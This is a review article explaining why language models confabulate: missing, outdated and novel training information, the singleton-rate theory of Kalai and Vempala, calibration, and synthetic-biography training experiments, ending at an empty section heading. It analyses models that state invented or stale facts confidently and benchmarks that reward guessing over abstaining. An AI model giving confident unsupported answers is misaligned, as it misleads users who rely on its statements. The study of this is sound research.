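# Missing, Outdated and New Information as Causes of Confabulation in Language Models

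## What confabulation is, and how missing, outdated and new information could cause it

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to follow. People use chatbots, which run on such models, to look up facts. A chatbot's wrong answers are often as fluent, specific and confident as its right ones. Confabulation, in its narrow sense, is an invented answer stated as fact, with no basis in the text the model learned from or in the prompt.

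In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. The training data may well have lacked the date, but three wrong answers do not establish this, since the date could be stored in the model's parameters even if this question does not elicit it. A missing date also does not by itself explain why the model failed to decline.

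### How a model acquires facts, and why they stop at a date

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts text from a very large corpus, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Facts get into the parameters as a by-product of predicting the sentences that state them, without anyone entering them one by one.

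In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with short passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, mixed into the data. They measured the probability that the model gave to the key phrase of a test sentence. It rose soon after the model trained on a passage, then fell as training continued on other text. When they inserted a passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, the small gains accumulated. This suggests that a model retains a fact when it encounters the fact often enough to outpace forgetting, which would explain why models do badly on long-tail facts, those that few documents mention. The experiment measured only the probabilities of phrases, so the claim that a lower probability leads to a wrong answer is an inference.

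Models also learn what an answer looks like before they learn the answer. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of made-up people that gave each person's birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and location. The models quickly learned which values occur and how often. Their performance then stalled for a while before they learned which value belonged to which person. As soon as they learned this, they began to give overconfident wrong values for people who were not in the data, although with less confidence than for people they had seen.

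Training data ends at some date, and a finished model's parameters do not change to reflect later events, such as a club sacking its coach. The reported cutoff is the date a developer gives for the end of the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, both June 2026. That model was released on September 1, so it was at least two months behind on its first day. Anthropic warns users in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may not have accurate information about events after the cutoff. The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model's answers on a given subject are current, and it may differ from the reported cutoff.

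### Why an answer comes out either way

For any prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Ordinary text nearly always continues "The coach of the club is" with a name, so names get most of the probability. No separate step checks whether the model has learned who the coach is.

Abstention, meaning declining to answer or saying that one does not know, is also a string of words, and it competes with the names the model could give. Post-training can make abstention more likely, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models makes it less likely. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, and abstaining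 scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score however small *p* is. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. The expected score of a guess is then *p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*.

A model can follow such a rule only if it is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. The argument is about incentives, and experiments are needed to measure how much guessing those incentives add in any particular model.

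### What researchers mean by the word

"Hallucination" is a more common and broader term than "confabulation". In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) apply it to fluent text that is factually inaccurate or lacks external support, including answers that ignore the user's instructions or contradict a supplied document. "Confabulation" usually means something narrower, but research groups disagree on what.

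In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes G12D. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong, lies told for a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Because confabulated answers vary, they test for them by sampling several answers to a question, usually ten, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in group *i*. The entropy is zero when all ten answers agree and about 2.3 when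 all ten differ.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) defines confabulation differently, for facts that change over time. It tested six models of two to nine billion parameters on 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners, and compared each answer with the full list of holders in Wikidata, a public database. An answer counts as confabulation only if the post has changed hands since the model's cutoff and the name is not on the list. A real holder missing from Wikidata would therefore count as invented.

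*ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark for errors in scientific answers, uses "confabulation" loosely, for any sentence that its makers altered to be false. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* combines two of the senses, defining confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge and therefore giving arbitrary or inconsistent answers. This definition assumes that insufficient knowledge and inconsistent answers occur together, which is an empirical claim that can fail in both directions. A model might invent a coach and give the same name ten times out of ten. It might also alternate between a club's former coach and its present one, so that its answers vary although neither name is invented.

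The narrow definition of confabulation, an answer with no basis in the training data or the prompt, does not depend on a test result, but it excludes a large class of common errors. Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B, which has training data to September 2022, who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. It answered Wolf, but Josh Shapiro had replaced Tom Wolf in January 2023. "Wolf" is a stale answer, one that was once true and has since been superseded. It is based on texts that were accurate when written, so it is not strictly invented. It is not arbitrary either, since Elbadry and colleagues found that models give the same outdated name across repeated samples, so a consistency check passes it as reliable. An unsupported answer is any answer stated as fact that is not borne out at the time of asking, which includes both confabulations and stale answers.

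### Three causes and their rivals

Information is missing when there is a coverage gap, meaning that a fact existed when the developers gathered the training data but appears in the data rarely or not at all. Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate on such facts to the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact occurs exactly once. Information is outdated, or stale, when a fact changed after the text the model learned it from was written. Something is novel when it cannot be in the training data because it came later, is private or does not exist. Events after the cutoff can make an old fact stale or create a novel one, but the model has an old answer to fall back on only when the fact is stale.

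A study that attributes confabulation to missing, outdated or new information has to rule out other explanations. The hardest to exclude is recall failure, in which the model cannot answer a question about a fact it has encoded, meaning one it can reproduce when given a context like the one it was learned in. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, point out that accuracy scores do not show whether a fact was never stored or is stored but out of reach. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) cites sampling studies in which facts present in the parameters did not appear in the output when the software always chose the most probable token. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models become able to recognise a fact and to recall it at different points in training.

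False statements in the training data can also cause wrong answers. For example, a model might repeat a gossip site's report of an appointment that never took place. This answer is not a confabulation, because it has a basis in the data, and it is not stale, because it was never true.

Faulty reasoning can produce a wrong answer even when the prompt contains all the information needed. In ten trials run by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The related model DeepSeek-R1 got the correct count, one, by spelling the word out in its thinking, the text a model generates to work on a question before it gives the final answer.

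A habit of guessing is a rival explanation for confabulation, but it works together with the others. A coverage gap can explain why a model has no right answer to give, but not why it answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues note that a system which answered a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate, however large its gaps. Missing information therefore causes confabulation only in a model disposed to answer, and a study can measure the effect of the gap only if it holds that disposition steady.

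### Who coaches club X?

Suppose someone puts this question to a chatbot without web search, the chatbot answers "Jansen", and Jansen does not coach club X.

The club may be obscure, playing in a regional league, with only two newspaper pages in the corpus that name its coach. The model has learned what coaches in that country tend to be called, and perhaps that a Jansen coaches somewhere nearby. Its answer is then a confabulation caused by a coverage gap. Llama-2-7B did something similar when Elbadry and colleagues asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026. It answered Bilić, but the coach was Jelavić. Bilić is the name of a real coach, so the model invented only the connection to the club. The club had also changed coaches after the model's cutoff, so even perfect coverage up to 2022 would have produced a different wrong name.

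If the club is instead well known and Jansen coached it until a month after the cutoff, the answer is outdated because the training data is outdated. But a change after the cutoff does not always lead to an outdated answer. When asked about posts that had changed hands since its cutoff, Llama-2-7B named a former holder 355 times and someone who had never held the post 864 times, according to Wikidata's lists. The model may never have learned the old holders of many of these posts either, in which case outdated and missing information would both contribute to the same answer.

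In another version, Jansen left two years before the cutoff, and the training data name both him and his successor. "Jansen" is still a stale answer, but the cutoff cannot be the cause. Ten years of match reports mention the old coach and only two years of them mention the new one, and the model gives the older name. If the model can name the successor when given the right passage, this is a recall failure. If it cannot, because the successor appears in only a handful of pages, it is a coverage gap that looks like staleness. Such cases are common. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, named a former holder 545 times where the right one had taken over before its cutoff, and 127 times where the change came afterwards. An outdated name is therefore poor evidence of an outdated training set. The ratio is also a poor measure of how often each error occurs in ordinary use, because few of the posts had changed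 hands since the model's cutoff of June 2024 and many of the questions concerned earlier years.

Finally, the club may not exist, because the questioner made it up or misremembered its name. The answer is then a confabulation caused by novelty, like those that Zucchet and colleagues' models produced about people who were not in their training data. The question also contributes, because it presupposes that the club exists and has a coach.

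The user sees "Jansen" every time. The word alone does not reveal which of the four histories lies behind it, and several research designs try to recover that history by other means:

- An experimenter can train models on text in which a fact appears a chosen number of times, or never, and compare their answers.
- Where a training corpus is open, researchers can count the documents that name both the club and its coach, and look for false reports that the model has repeated.
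- A tester can show the model the passage in which the fact originally stood, cut off just before the coach's name, to find out whether the fact is encoded.
- Two models with different cutoffs can receive the same question about a post that changed hands in between, as Elbadry and colleagues arranged for twelve pairs of models.
- Questions about made-up clubs, or about events after the cutoff, rule out the possibility that the model learned the answer in training.
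- A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations (the values it computes while processing a prompt), can test whether missing and superseded facts leave different traces.
- Developers can vary the penalty for wrong answers in otherwise identical post-training and measure how much of the error comes from guessing.
- Running the same chatbot with web search switched on and off shows which errors disappear once current text is within reach.

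## Theory: why facts seen only once lead to errors

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model whose probabilities are accurate will produce false statements at roughly the rate at which facts occur exactly once in its training corpus. This holds even if the corpus contains no false statements, the world never changes, and the model learns from the corpus as well as any algorithm could. The corpus is finite, so it still leaves some facts out. The setting also excludes leading questions, so false data, outdated data and leading questions cannot explain the errors.

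### Facts that follow no pattern

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts. One example in the paper is that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a place called Salumeria last Tuesday. Someone who had read a million such reports still could not tell whether this one was true. The inequality 17 < 252395 is different, because it follows from a rule that a model can learn even if nobody has ever written that particular inequality down. Kalai and Vempala leave facts of that sort out. They use "factoid" for any plausible statement of the arbitrary kind, true or false, and make these assumptions:

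- The training data are *n* independent draws from one fixed source of documents.
- Each document contains at most one factoid.
- Every factoid in the training data is true.
- False factoids far outnumber true ones. The ratio of true to false is at most *R*, a small number (the paper writes it as e^−*s*).
- Given the training data, all unobserved factoids are equally likely to be true ("regular facts"), and the source is expected to state each of them equally often ("regular probabilities").
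- The model generates text without a prompt.

The proof requires no assumptions about the model's architecture or training algorithm. A relaxed version allows some unobserved factoids to be more likely than others, up to *r* times the average.

### Estimating how much is missing

The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source states a fact absent from the training data. It can be estimated from the training data by the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by the number of documents. Alan Turing found this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

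A document's fact is absent from the other *n* − 1 documents exactly when it is a singleton, a fact that occurs once. The singleton rate is therefore the share of documents that would have added a new fact if they had come last, which approximates the chance that the next document will add one.

A fact with probability *p* is absent from *n* documents with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the expected missing mass is Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. It occurs exactly once with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), so the expected singleton rate is Σ *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). The two sums differ by at most 1/*n*. In any one sample, the missing mass and the singleton rate differ by at most 3√(ln(4/*δ*)/*n*) with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

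The predicted errors come from facts that never appear in the training data, and the singletons only indicate how many such facts there are. The proof would therefore hold even if the model memorised every singleton. Real models may also fail to retain a fact after one exposure, as the OLMo experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests, but that would be an additional source of error.

Kalai and Vempala give three reasons to expect many facts to appear only once, even in a corpus the size of the web. They argue that developers remove duplicates from training corpora, that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears once however large the collection grows, and that meeting notes and online posts are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats. However, they do not count such facts in any real corpus.

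### From missing facts to false statements

The second ingredient is calibration, which Kalai and Vempala measure over whole facts because a fact can be worded in many ways and the probability of any one wording means little. They group factoids to which the model gives about the same probability. If the model is calibrated, that probability equals the average probability of the group's factoids in the source. Miscalibration, *M*, is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the model's distribution and the one obtained by averaging the source's probabilities within each group.

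The argument then has three steps:

1. The source devotes some share of its statements to facts that are not in the training data, and the singleton rate estimates that share.
2. A calibrated model gives about the same share of its own probability to factoids it has not observed.
3. Almost all unobserved factoids are false, and the model has no basis for picking out the true ones, so nearly all of that share falls on falsehoods.

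With the error terms included, the following holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − *M* − 3*R*/*δ* − √(6 ln(6/*δ*)/*n*)

The third term, 3*R*/*δ*, accounts for unobserved factoids that happen to be true and for probability that shifts between observed and unobserved factoids when the groups are averaged. The last term accounts for error in Turing's estimate. In the relaxed version, the third term becomes 3*rR*/*δ*. Without the assumption of regular probabilities, it becomes 3*rnR*/*δ*, which grows with the size of the corpus.

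In general, a much stronger bound is not possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that memorises the training data and outputs a random unobserved factoid at a rate equal to the singleton rate. Its hallucination rate is never higher than the singleton rate.

Good prediction alone does not guarantee calibration. Kalai and Vempala imagine a program that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its prediction loss per document exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is little for a long document. Kalai and colleagues later argued that training should nevertheless lead to a weak form of calibration. If a model assigns too much total probability to statements whose individual probabilities exceed some threshold, scaling those probabilities down would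 reduce the training loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. The argument assumes a model flexible enough to make this adjustment. The available evidence is indirect. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

### A thousand birthdays

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, such as "X was born on 4 January", and 200 of them are about people it mentions only once. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 0.2, so about a fifth of any further statements from the same source would be about people not in the corpus. A calibrated model assigns about a fifth of its probability to pairs of person and date that are not in the corpus, and a guessed date for an unknown person is right about one time in 365. If the model generates 1,000 birthday statements,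 about 200 should therefore be false.

This is an estimate, and the guarantee is much weaker. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so *R* is 1/364. At 99% confidence, the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the fourth is 0.20. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the lower bound is then 0.2 − 0.82 − 0.20 = −0.82, which is uninformative because a rate can't be negative. At 50% confidence, the two terms shrink to 0.02 and 0.12, and the lower bound rises to about 6%.

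More data would shrink only the fourth term. The third term shrinks as the number of false alternatives to each true statement grows. If the statements give full dates of birth spread over a century, each true date has about 36,500 false alternatives. With a million such statements, 200,000 of which appear only once, the bound at 99% confidence is 0.2 − 0.008 − 0.006, or nearly 19%.

Birthdays also do not fit the assumptions exactly. Once the corpus gives a person's birthday, the other 364 dates are false, so the unobserved statements are not all equally likely to be true. The relaxed version covers this case. If the corpus covers half of the people in the source, *r* is about 2 and the third term doubles.

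Miscalibration reduces the lower bound on the hallucination rate. With *M* at 0.05, the estimate of at least 20% falls to at least 15%. A model that only repeats statements from the corpus makes no false ones, but it gives zero probability to a group of statements that the source produces a fifth of the time. Its miscalibration is therefore at least 0.2, so the bound allows it to make no errors. But miscalibration does not guarantee fewer errors. A model that invented a birthday in half its statements would also be badly calibrated, and its hallucination rate would be far above the lower bound.

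### Questions, and the option of not answering

People usually ask a model about a particular person, and the model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to prompts and to "I don't know", and the peer-reviewed version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contains the same main results. They start from a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test items are valid statements from the source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Without prompts, their theorem is:

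error rate of generation ≥ 2 × error rate of judging − *V*/*E* − calibration gap

Here *V* is the number of valid statements. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's total probability for statements above the threshold and the source's.

The factor of two comes from comparing the two tasks on either side of the threshold. A false statement above the threshold has a weight of 1/(2*E*) in the judging test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/*E*, more than twice as much. The other kind of misjudgement is a valid statement below the threshold. If the calibration gap is small, the model gives about as much total probability to statements below the threshold as the source does. Valid statements there can take up at most *V*/*E* of the model's probability, so the rest goes to errors.

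To apply this to birthdays, Kalai and colleagues define a singleton as a prompt that appears exactly once in the *N* training examples with an answer other than "I don't know". If a person is absent from the data, nothing the model has learned depends on that person's birthday. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore treats the birthday as if someone had drawn it at random after training ended. Judging such statements is then a coin toss, with an error rate of one half, and doubling one half gives back the whole of the missing mass. With probability at least 99%:

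error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − calibration gap

In this version, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays, and the 2 stands for the two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The term that depends on the number of wrong answers falls from 0.82 in the earlier bound to about 0.005, but the sampling term is larger. For 1,000 birthday statements it is 2.4, so the bound is again below zero and gives no information. If the singleton rate stays at 20%, the bound rises above zero at about 330,000 statements and reaches 8% at a million and 18% at 100 million. The common claim that a 20% singleton rate implies at least 20% errors is an approximation for very large corpora.

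Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data does not remove the problem. In the theorem, the source answers some questions and abstains on others, and a calibrated model abstains about as often as the source does. The people who wrote down a birthday generally had some way of finding it out, but the model answers about as often as they did without having their information.

### Why the model answers anyway

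The missing mass depends on the source and how much of it the corpus includes, whereas the decision to answer depends on the model. After pretraining, the model's tendency to answer reflects how often people in the corpus answered, but post-training can change this tendency without adding any facts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do not do enough to reduce guessing because they compare models by accuracy, which rewards guessing over abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong on more than three quarters of them, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Even so, o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

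The 2026 paper adds an experiment with a simple remedy, in which a model answers the question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. Kalai and colleagues tested this on four models from 2025. They scored the results both by plain accuracy and with one point deducted for each error, a penalty stated in the question.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score with announced penalty, no check | Score with announced penalty, with check |
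|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in all four models, but a developer who selected by accuracy would reject it every time. Models with the check also scored higher when the graders deducted the point without announcing it, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the ranking. Announcing the penalty did affect behaviour. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was hidden and 0.18 when the question stated it. With an announced penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher than they did.

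This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it does not show how much of these models' guessing results from such scores, because the experiment used finished models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has a drawback, since users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

### Whether errors exist, and how many

A proof that a model must make some errors is much weaker than a proof of how often it makes them. Most language models give every string of words at least a tiny probability, so they always have some chance of producing falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala point this out and focus on the error rate, since one false statement in a trillion would not be a problem.

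Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, distinguish innovation from hallucination. A model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and its innovation rate is the total of that probability. Hallucination requires innovation, because the framework assumes that everything in the training data is true. Conversely, they prove that a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − *K*/*U*, where *K* is the maximum number of facts in the source and *U* is the number of unobserved statements. For birthdays, *K*/*U* is about 1/364, so the probability is at least about 99.7%. The result holds whether or not the model is calibrated, so a model has to stop making statements that are not in its training data to avoid hallucinating.

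On the rate, Das and Srivastava examine the version of the older bound that does without regular probabilities. Stated in terms of the missing mass, it is:

hallucination rate ≥ missing mass − *M* − *K*(*n* + 1)/(*δU*)

The last term grows with the number of training documents, *n*. Once *n* exceeds *U*/*K* − 1, the term is larger than 1 and the bound is vacuous. In the birthday example this happens at about 363 statements, so a corpus of 1,000 is already too large. A vacuous bound does not show that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Assuming regular probabilities removes *n* from the term, but this assumption is strong because sources usually mention some people far more often than others.

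Das and Srivastava avoid both the assumption and the dependence on *n* by starting from the innovation rate. They show that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate times 1 − *K*/(*δU*). If the birthday model gives 20% of its probability to unobserved statements, and all of these are equally likely to be true, then at least 14.5% of its output is false at 99% confidence. This bound holds for a corpus of any size. More data can still help, because the bound applies only to the innovation that remains, and a larger corpus can leave less for the model to invent.

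The result is much weaker when translated back into missing mass, because the missing mass is divided by *K* + 1. With 1,000 people in the source, a missing mass of 20% guarantees only a hallucination rate of at least about 0.02%, and subtracting the other error terms lowers that minimum further. The newer theory therefore shows that hallucinations occur under weaker assumptions, but the prediction that the error rate roughly equals the singleton rate still depends on the stronger ones.

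In the paper's small experiments, Das and Srivastava trained simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. They asked human and machine judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts the judges rejected closely tracked the innovation rate. But a text can pass for a review without anything in it being true, so the judges were mostly testing whether the texts made sense.

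### Where the theory applies

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala say that post-training can reduce hallucination at the expense of calibration, so their result does not mean that every language model must hallucinate. Other researchers have argued from computability theory that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply on OpenAI's website that it is not, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that any model could find. Das and Srivastava also cite a 2025 paper by Suzuki and colleagues, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. That objection has force against proofs that some hallucination must occur, but a lower bound concerns the rate, which is not negligible for a calibrated base model (one that has had only pretraining)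 with a large missing mass. For a finished chatbot, which has had post-training, the singleton rate predicts neither a minimum nor a maximum hallucination rate.

The theory also gives no reason to expect errors on facts that occur repeatedly. Base models should rarely get national capitals wrong, and Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely do. References to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Their singleton rate should be low because authors, publishers and indexes repeat them across many pages, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models lack the capacity to store so many titles, and Kalai and colleagues similarly suggest that models represent such facts poorly. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is right, models confabulate about some facts that the corpus covers well, so a high error rate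 does not prove that coverage is poor.

The judging theorem also covers errors that occur even though the training data contain all the information needed. For example, a model that predicts from only the last two words cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

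Many real facts can be partly inferred from other facts. A person's name suggests a nationality, and a club's league narrows down who might coach it. Kalai and Vempala note that such patterns make *r* very large, which makes the bound uninformative, but may also reduce hallucination, since an informed guess is more often right.

Users do not ask about facts in the proportions in which those facts appear in a corpus. The extension to prompts treats the training data as question-and-answer pairs with the same mix of questions that the model later receives. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails. Error rates could also be lower, for instance if users ask mainly about famous people. Some prompts have no true completion, such as Kalai and Vempala's example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...".

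The theory describes confabulations but does not cover outdated answers. It counts every statement in the training data as true, so a model that names a club's former coach, as the corpus does, has made no error by its definition. Turing's estimate likewise concerns the next document from the same source, and a corpus gathered before an election contains no information about how often people will ask who won it. The theory does suggest that the last weeks before a cutoff may contain unusually many singletons, even about subjects that the rest of the corpus covers thoroughly. Kalai and Vempala expect references to recur, but they make an exception for very new publications because other pages have not yet had time to mention them.

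The theory is difficult to check on commercial models because outsiders can rarely count the facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala also concede that measuring their form of calibration requires too much computation for many models. They suggest testing with made-up data in which every fact has a single wording. Kalai and colleagues report that a later test by Miao and Kearns largely supports the predicted relationship.

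## Training experiments that vary what the model sees

Researchers who write the training data know exactly how often each fact occurs in it. They can repeat a fact, leave it out, move the text's cutoff date or add new facts later, and then see how the model's errors change. Most of these experiments use small models and invented or simplified facts, and few of the models learned to decline a question.

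### How often a fact appears

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the singleton-rate bound most directly, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. Each fact was a list of six entries from the film database IMDb: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. To vary the singleton rate, they copied each fact a random number of times, then drew 10,000 statements as training data. Each trained model generated 10,000 statements, and any that was not a true fact counted as a hallucination.

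The hallucination rate rose in roughly a straight line, from about 0% when no fact was a singleton to about 50% when all of them were. The bound gives only a minimum hallucination rate, the singleton rate minus miscalibration, so it does not predict this slope. Miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate in these models, so the hallucination rate could stay at about half the singleton rate without violating the bound. Miao and Kearns found that the exact numbers varied with the model and the data, so they claim only the direction of the relationships.

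The experiment does not isolate missing facts as the cause. A bigram model predicts a film's year from the genre alone, so it can join half of one true statement to half of another even when both are common. Models that used more of the preceding text hallucinated less but showed the same relationship. Every training set also had the same number of statements, so models trained on sets with more repeats, and therefore lower singleton rates, had fewer different facts to learn as well as more exposure to each one.

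Miao and Kearns then held the singleton rate fixed and changed the calibration. They counted 312 of the 5,000 statements in a corpus, about 6%, one extra time. Miscalibration rose, and in some cases the hallucination rate halved. The hallucination rate fell most where singletons were most common.

A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose that each of the first five entries in a true statement has two equally common successors in the training data. A bigram model that starts on this statement has a 1/2 chance of staying on it at each of the five steps, or about 3% overall. If the statement counts twice, the chance is 2/3 at each step and about 13% overall. The model then produces the statement more often than the source does, so it is less well calibrated, but it also has less probability left for false mixtures. Miao and Kearns similarly explain that the extra weight moves probability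 towards statements the model is already confident in, and away from the region where true singletons and plausible falsehoods are hard to tell apart. When they gave every statement the extra count, the proportions and the hallucination rate returned to their previous values.

They repeated the test by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of text. They fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, older language models with fewer than a billion parameters, on biographies of made-up people. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained at lower rates again hallucinated less. For T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%.

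That reduction applies to text the model generates freely. Miao and Kearns also had the model complete prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is", which is closer to how people use a chatbot. On these prompts, the error rate stayed about the same after the repetition began, while it kept falling slowly in a model trained without repetition. The repetition therefore reduced false statements when the model could write about anyone, but did not make it more accurate about a particular person.

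Repeating facts late in training, which worked for T5, increased hallucinations in GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating them at the start reduced GPT-2's hallucinations by 8–10%. Repeating them at both stages made little difference to any of the models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong.

### Biographies of people who do not exist

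Many experiments on factual learning adapt a design from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Its basic dataset contains six-sentence biographies of 100,000 made-up people, with about 50 possible templates for each sentence. A program draws each person's birth date, university, employer and other details independently, so a model cannot infer one from another. The only exception is the city where they work, which depends on the employer.

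Because the details come from lists of known length, researchers can calculate how much information a biography contains. A birth date with 67,200 possible values contains about 16 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the design, reports a total of about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

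In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used this measure to find out how much a model can store. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on the biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million people, with 1,000 exposures to each person. The models stored at most 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters could store the details of about 42,000 people. Models with at least one parameter for every 1.8 bits in the data learned the facts almost perfectly.

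These figures bear on Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references because they lack the capacity to store so many titles. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, equivalent to the biographies of nearly 300 million people. This extrapolates well beyond the sizes that Allen-Zhu and Li tested, and a real model also needs parameters for grammar and everything else it learns. Even so, the estimate makes lack of space a doubtful explanation for errors about well-known books. Too little exposure is a more plausible explanation, because the estimate assumes 1,000 exposures and many books and articles probably get far fewer.

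Zucchet and colleagues measured how overconfident their models were about people absent from the training data by comparing them with a baseline that uses only how common each value is. If one person in 200 was born in Shanghai, the baseline gives each of these people a 0.5% chance of having been born there. In the main experiments, they trained a network with 44 million parameters on the biographies of 64,000 people and tested it on 16,000 others.

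The network matched the baseline during its early stall, whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. Soon after the stall, its predictions for the 16,000 strangers became worse than the baseline's because it put too much probability on particular wrong values.

A model that knew only the overall frequencies would still usually be wrong if it had to name a stranger's birthplace, but it would give its answer a low probability, so missing information alone does not explain the network's additional confidence. That confidence arose as the network learned about other people. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a network might confuse an unfamiliar name with stored ones, and more so as it stores more names. In a preliminary check, however, increasing the number of people did not noticeably change the network's confidence about strangers. The network was still less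 confident about strangers than about people it had seen, so low confidence gives some indication that an answer is unfounded.

They also made some people more common than others. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as each of the rest. By the end of training, the network answered correctly about the celebrities but got only about half of the facts right for everyone else. All of these facts were in the training data, so the errors came from facts appearing too rarely. Further training on the less common people raised accuracy for them to nearly 70%.

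These biographies leave out much of what makes real text difficult, since every statement is true, no fact changes, and nothing about one person helps predict facts about another. The networks also weren't trained to decline to answer, so the experiments measure how confident a model is in a wrong value but not whether a chatbot would state it.

### When a common fact displaces a rare one

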